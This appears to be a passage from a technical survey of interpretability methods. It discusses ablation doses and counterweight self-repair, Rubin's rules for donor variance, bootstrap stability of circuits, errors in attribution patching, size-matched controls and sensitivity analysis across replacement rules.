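Khemais found a milder disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values from a list of keys, where a marker showed whether the query gave the key directly or in code. Patching one MLP layer changed 85% of the answers. Ablating the weights that fed the same layer left 57% of the answers correct, so the layer was necessary for some answers but not for most.

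The formula assumes that carriers add up independently, but in a real transformer, ablating an attention head also changes the input to the MLP layer that follows. Across 39 combinations of ablated components, predictions tended to be less accurate when these interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83). In the first 14 combinations, a clear threshold seemed to separate accurate from inaccurate predictions, but it failed when Khemais tested all 39.

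### Self-repair and the size of an ablation

Ablating a component often does less damage than its normal contribution would suggest, because later components change their outputs and partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, recount earlier explanations. The researchers who mapped the indirect-object circuit described backup heads that take over when the main ones are ablated. *The Hydra Effect* reported compensation between whole layers. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of the effect to normalisation, which rescales the signal after the ablation, and part to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

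Ahmad and colleagues propose that much apparent repair comes from components that follow a fixed rule rather than responding to damage. They call such a component a counterweight. Suppose a core component adds 3 to the score for the correct answer, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the core adds, so the total is 2. Removing the core's signal lowers the total to 0, a loss of 2 instead of 3. The later component's contribution has moved from −1 to 0, which looks like repair even though its rule has not changed.

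A single ablation cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, so they varied the size of the intervention. For a prompt and a partner with the opposite answer, let m be the midpoint of the core's two activations, and Δ the partner's activation minus the prompt's own. Setting the core to v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the model unmodified, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the core its value on the partner prompt. Ordinary ablations also have doses, although the experimenter does not choose them. If the core's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −3 for the true statement, which reverses the signal, and +3 for the false one, which strengthens it.

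They tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons formed the core and accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. Ahmad and colleagues then examined 81 later directions whose weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity. If these directions behave as proposed, the contribution of each should follow a straight line:

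contribution = constant + γλ.

A negative slope γ indicates a counterweight, and a positive one indicates a relay that passes on the core's signal. The slope differed reliably from zero in 68 of the 81 directions: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A backup that stayed inactive until the core failed would have produced a bend in the line.

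The coupling also tended to be stronger for directions whose input weights better matched the core's output weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This is consistent with a connection that exists before any ablation, although the weight match predicted a direction's effect in the unmodified model about as well.

These results support a standing coupling in this task, but they do not show that it replaces the earlier explanations in general. The tests covered one kind of question and used directions chosen for their vocabulary. The response also levelled off at doses beyond −1, which zero ablation can easily reach. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. But they swapped the core's values between prompts, which may not shrink the overall signal the way deletion can, so normalisation may matter more in ordinary ablation studies.

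The evidence on backup heads in GPT-2 small is mixed. Ahmad and colleagues' intervention could reach ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, and seven followed the straight line, all as counterweights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four supposed backups that resemble the main name-copying heads. Three had almost the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, so they weren't backing up those heads in this test. The noising effect of the fourth grew by 0.10 when the researchers ablated the main heads. Two other backup heads changed more. The effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the other went from harming the answer (−0.36) to supporting it (+0.24), as a counterweight can at a large enough dose. Each comparison used only one size of ablation, so it cannot show whether these heads changed gradually or switched on.

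## Uncertainty, control comparisons and sensitivity analysis

A single run of a patched network has no sampling error, because the same weights, prompt and donor always produce the same output. Uncertainty arises when an experimenter generalises to other prompts, donors or replacement values. Rubin's rules, which pool the results of multiple imputation, measure a similar kind of uncertainty.

### Rubin's rules

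The pooled estimate is the average of the results from m completed copies of the dataset. *Why and when multiple imputation works*, another section of van Buuren's textbook, derives its variance:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

W is the average variance of the separate estimates and reflects uncertainty from observing a sample instead of a whole population. B is the variance between the estimates and reflects uncertainty about the missing values. The term B/m accounts for the limited number of copies.

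The same calculation works for resampled donors. Suppose an experimenter patches an attention head on 100 prompts, using the same donor for all of them, and records the average fall in the logit difference. Repeating this with five different donors gives averages of 0.30, 0.50, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.50. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, then W = 1²/100 = 0.01.

1. The overall average is 0.40.
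2. The squared deviations from it add up to 0.16, so B = 0.16/4 = 0.04.
3. The total variance is T = 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.04 = 0.058, and the standard error is √0.058 ≈ 0.24.

Ignoring the variation between donors gives a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.20 to 0.60. Rubin's rules, which include that variation, give an interval of about −0.19 to 0.99, so even the sign of the effect is uncertain. Adding prompts would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave the standard error at 0.22. Donors account for 83% of the variance. In a survey, a share above one half means the imputation model influences the result more than the main analysis does.

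### Where the analogy fails

Rubin's rules assume that every missing entry has one true value that the analyst does not know, whereas in a removal test the experimenter knows the original value and deliberately replaces it.

Reiter (2003) studied a closer precedent in *Inference for Partially Synthetic, Public Use Microdata Sets*. Statistical agencies sometimes protect privacy by replacing sensitive survey answers, such as high incomes, with imputed ones before publication. Reiter showed that the variance is then W + B/m. Rubin's formula adds another B to account for the random process that created the gaps, but here the agency chose which answers to replace. In a simulation that replaced 20 of 100 values, the actual variance of the estimate was 1.10. Reiter's formula gave 1.07 on average and Rubin's gave 1.42.

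W can also drop out. Vink and van Buuren (2014), in *Pooling multiple imputations when the sample happens to be the population*, point out that there is no sampling variance if the data already cover everyone of interest. The same applies to an experimenter who cares only about the prompts in a particular benchmark. For donors drawn at random, the appropriate standard error therefore depends on the question:

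| Quantity of interest | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect on all prompts, with these five donors | W | 0.10 |
| Average effect on all prompts, over all donors | W + B/m | 0.13 |
| Average effect on these 100 prompts, over all donors | B/m | 0.09 |
| Effect on all prompts, with one new donor | W + B + B/m | 0.24 |

The figure of 0.24 is appropriate for predicting what another laboratory would find with a single donor of its own, but it overstates the uncertainty about the average over donors.

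Rubin's rules also require "proper" imputations. One condition is that the filled-in data give, on average, the same result as the complete data would have. If that result is a model's mean output, removal with proper imputations would have an average effect of zero. Random donors do not meet this condition, and a removal test does not need them to.

Variation between donors may also be part of the effect under study. Suppose the head detects repeated names, and only the donor that gave 0.10 contains one. The low result is then evidence of what the head does, and pooling would hide it. Experimenters should therefore report the result for each donor as well as the average.

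### The stability of discovered circuits

Prompts are a second source of variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the search for a circuit as an estimation problem. Each connection in the network has an importance score for every pair of prompt and donor. The search program averages these scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections.

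When the scores in GPT-2 small were calculated exactly, by patching every connection, a connection's score typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the gradient estimates of edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Scores that vary this much can still have a precise average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 5% of the mean. A circuit is less stable than the averages used to select its connections, because a small error in an average can move a connection across the cut-off.

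To measure how much circuits vary with the sample of prompts, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets, which are random samples of the original prompts with repetition, and searched for a circuit in each. They used EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated datasets, the index was 0.79. Bootstrapping is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the lower figure may exaggerate the sampling error.

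The search settings also affected which connections were found. For a task about comparing years, two searches in a Llama model produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with an index of 0.086, which implies only three shared connections. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well. The searches differed both in the replacement value and in how they combined scores across prompts. Changing only the replacement value, from a mean to a donor's activation, produced a circuit of 16 connections. Its index of 0.571 with the 28-connection circuit implies that all 16 were among those 28. The method of combining scores therefore explains most of the disagreement in this case. The difference in size also lowers the index, since even a 10-connection circuit entirely within the larger one would have an index of only 0.36.

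Li and Subramani found a similar dependence on method. Their two search methods produced circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while one of the methods, EAP-IG, produced circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. But low overlap does not prove that circuits work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of rare or common tokens from five language models. The overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, yet connections found only in the circuit for one frequency range still improved accuracy on other ranges, by 81% to 97% as much as on their own range.

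### Errors from the gradient approximation

EAP belongs to a family of methods called attribution patching, which avoid running a separate experiment for every component. If M is the model's score and a patch changes an activation from a to a + δ, the exact effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching approximates it by the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. This first-order approximation assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate.

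For example, let M(a) = a³, and suppose the patch changes a from 1 to 2. The exact effect is 7. The gradient at 1 is 3, so the first-order estimate is 3. A second-order correction adds half the second derivative times δ², which is also 3, raising the estimate to 6. Splitting the change into two equal steps and correcting each gives 6.75, which reduces the error from 1 to 0.25.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply this correction to language models:

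effect ≈ ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A second backward pass through the network supplies the last term without computing the whole matrix. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it, so most of the error arises in later layers.

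They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to get a reliability score. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 correctly indicated that the estimate was unreliable, and the correction moved the head to 12th.

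The next table shows the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

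For Pythia, the patch changed the activation so much that a single correction overshot. For Gemma, the correction barely helped.

Another option is to measure some effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a random sample of components, chosen to cover both small and large estimates. They then add the median error in this sample to the estimates for the rest, which amounts to imputing the unmeasured effects. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

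These studies define error as the distance from exact patching with the same donor. A perfect correction would therefore reproduce any misleading effect of that donor. The total error has two parts:

estimate − quantity of interest = (estimate − exact effect) + (exact effect − quantity of interest).

More computation can reduce the first part. The second depends on the replacement value and remains even if the experimenter patches every component exactly.

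When researchers use gradients to compare replacement values, they can easily confuse approximation error with a real difference between replacement rules. Zero may lie further from the original activation than a matched donor's value does, and the second-order error grows with the square of that distance. Two rules might therefore appear to disagree only because the approximation is worse for one of them. Researchers can check for this by exactly patching a few components under both rules.

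### Controls of the same size

Even when an effect is measured exactly, it may depend more on how far the replacement moves the network's state than on losing what the component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a control for this. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and carry information forward.

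Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds x̄ − x to the residual stream. The control adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so the disturbance keeps its size and location but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The researchers ran both interventions on 50,000 photographs and averaged the control over ten shuffles. They define the content effect as the accuracy under the control minus the accuracy under mean replacement.

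In the smallest MambaVision model, the content effect averaged −0.016 percentage points over 12 blocks, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016. Two classifiers without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, were used to check that the test can detect content. The content share in the table is the typical content effect divided by the typical loss of accuracy, so it is 0 if the control reproduces all of that loss.

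| Model | Average accuracy loss per block, in points | Blocks with a significant content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

Content effects were small in MambaVision-T mainly because removing any one of its blocks did little harm. Relative to that harm, content mattered about as much as it did in Swin-T.

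Ablating block L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, but the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29 points. This suggests that the network is sensitive to any disturbance at that location. Without the control, an analysis would have ranked L2B4 as the most important block.

The content of the attention blocks is important, but the single-block tests missed information that the blocks carry jointly. Ablating all six blocks together caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate losses. The loss was only 7.8 points in a control that used the same shuffle for all the blocks in each stage of the network.

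The number of shuffles and the size of the images used to calculate the means also affected the conclusions. In the largest model, three blocks seemed to have content effects after one shuffle, but none remained significant after ten. With larger images, the average content effect was 0.23 points when the researchers calculated the means from images of that size, and −0.005 points when they reused means from smaller ones.

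The control and the ablation could each lower performance by one point for unrelated reasons, because the control adds noise but leaves the block's original output in place, whereas ablation removes that output. However, their rankings of the 12 blocks were similar (correlation 0.83), which makes a coincidence less likely.

Comparing a circuit with random components can show whether it matters for a task, but not whether it is specific to that task. Li and Subramani compared each circuit with a random set of components from outside it, matched in number and type. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set, so the circuit's components did matter. They then ablated circuits belonging to other tasks. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage on average than ablating the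 others, so these circuits were not very specific to their tasks.

### Varying the replacement rule

A control tests the interpretation of one replacement rule, while a sensitivity analysis checks whether a conclusion holds under several rules. Statisticians need sensitivity analyses because they cannot test whether data are missing at random (MAR).

The tutorial *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation* (2025) explains delta adjustment, a common method. The analyst imputes the missing values as if the data were MAR, adds a fixed amount δ to every imputed value, and pools the results with Rubin's rules. Repeating this with different values of δ shows how much the conclusion depends on the MAR assumption.

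In the MNAR survey, half of the men withheld their weight, and those who answered averaged 83 kg. If the men who withheld their weight average δ kg more than those who answered, the estimated mean for all men is 83 + δ/2. A claim that men average less than 84 kg then holds only if δ is below 2, so 2 is the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends deciding how to choose the range of values to test before seeing the results, which might otherwise influence the analyst's interpretation.

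In a removal test, the replacement rule takes the place of the sensitivity parameter δ. The experimenter states a claim and a list of rules, applies every rule to the same prompts and components, and reports which rules the claim holds under. A survey has one correct δ, although nobody knows its value, but replacement rules define different quantities, so there may be no correct rule. If the claim fails under some rules, it can still be true of the others, but the experimenter must say which ones.

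Several papers from 2026 make such comparisons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests whether neurons important for one task domain matter less for others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests CoAx, a method for finding heads that take over when others fail. *Circuit Condensation* uses extra training to concentrate a behaviour in a small circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether circuits work slightly better on the token frequencies they were derived from.

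| Source | Claim | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | Ablating a domain's neurons mainly harms that domain | Counterfactual, mean, zero | Holds. In one domain, the loss was 6.2 points with means and 8.5 with zeros, against 0.3 to 0.7 across domains |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | CoAx finds backup heads better than single ablation does | Zero, mean, resampled, Gaussian | Holds. AUC was 0.94 to 0.97, against 0.60 to 0.75 |
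| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Connections specific to a frequency range help most on that range | Resampled, zero, mean | Holds only with resampling, where the advantage was 1.6 to 2.9 points |
| *Circuit Condensation* | Small circuits preserve accuracy on a code-documentation task | Counterfactual, mean | Depends on the model. Accuracy under mean ablation was 0.00 for two circuits and 0.92 for a third |

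A report should also state how informative each rule was. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the small advantage in the third row to resampling itself. But zero ablation reduced their larger models almost to chance, where a small advantage would be hard to detect. Mean ablation provides better evidence for their explanation, because it left the circuits with 14% to 68% accuracy and still showed no significant advantage. However, a non-significant result does not prove that the advantage is absent.

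Some rules also have a numerical setting, which allows a closer equivalent of a tipping-point analysis. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with noise at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. Testing only one strength would not have shown whether the circuit was stable across the range.

### Agreement among rules with the same fault

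A conclusion that holds under several rules is more convincing if their errors tend to differ. If five rules have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, averaging their results gives an error variance only 8% lower than that of a single rule. Zero and mean ablation have highly correlated errors in models whose average activations are close to zero, because they insert almost the same value.

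A fault shared by two removal methods can be harder to see because the methods still agree. In MambaVision-T, mean ablation and resampling ranked the 12 blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, and both put L2B4 first. The shuffled control also put L2B4 first. Resampling inserts only outputs that the block really produces, but its agreement with mean ablation is not independent confirmation, because all three interventions disturb the residual stream at the same location. Resampling disturbs it about √2 times as much as mean ablation does, because the difference between two independent outputs has twice the variance of the difference between one output and the mean.

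Comparing replacement rules with opposite faults provides better evidence. Resampling can exaggerate a component's importance by inserting misleading information, while conditional replacement can hide it by restoring the missing value. A large effect under conditional replacement is therefore unlikely to result from that rule's usual fault, and the same is true of a small effect under resampling. The second inference has exceptions, such as the network that outputs a², where resampling had no effect. Neither rule controls for a location that is sensitive to any disturbance, so the comparison still needs a control disturbance of the same size.
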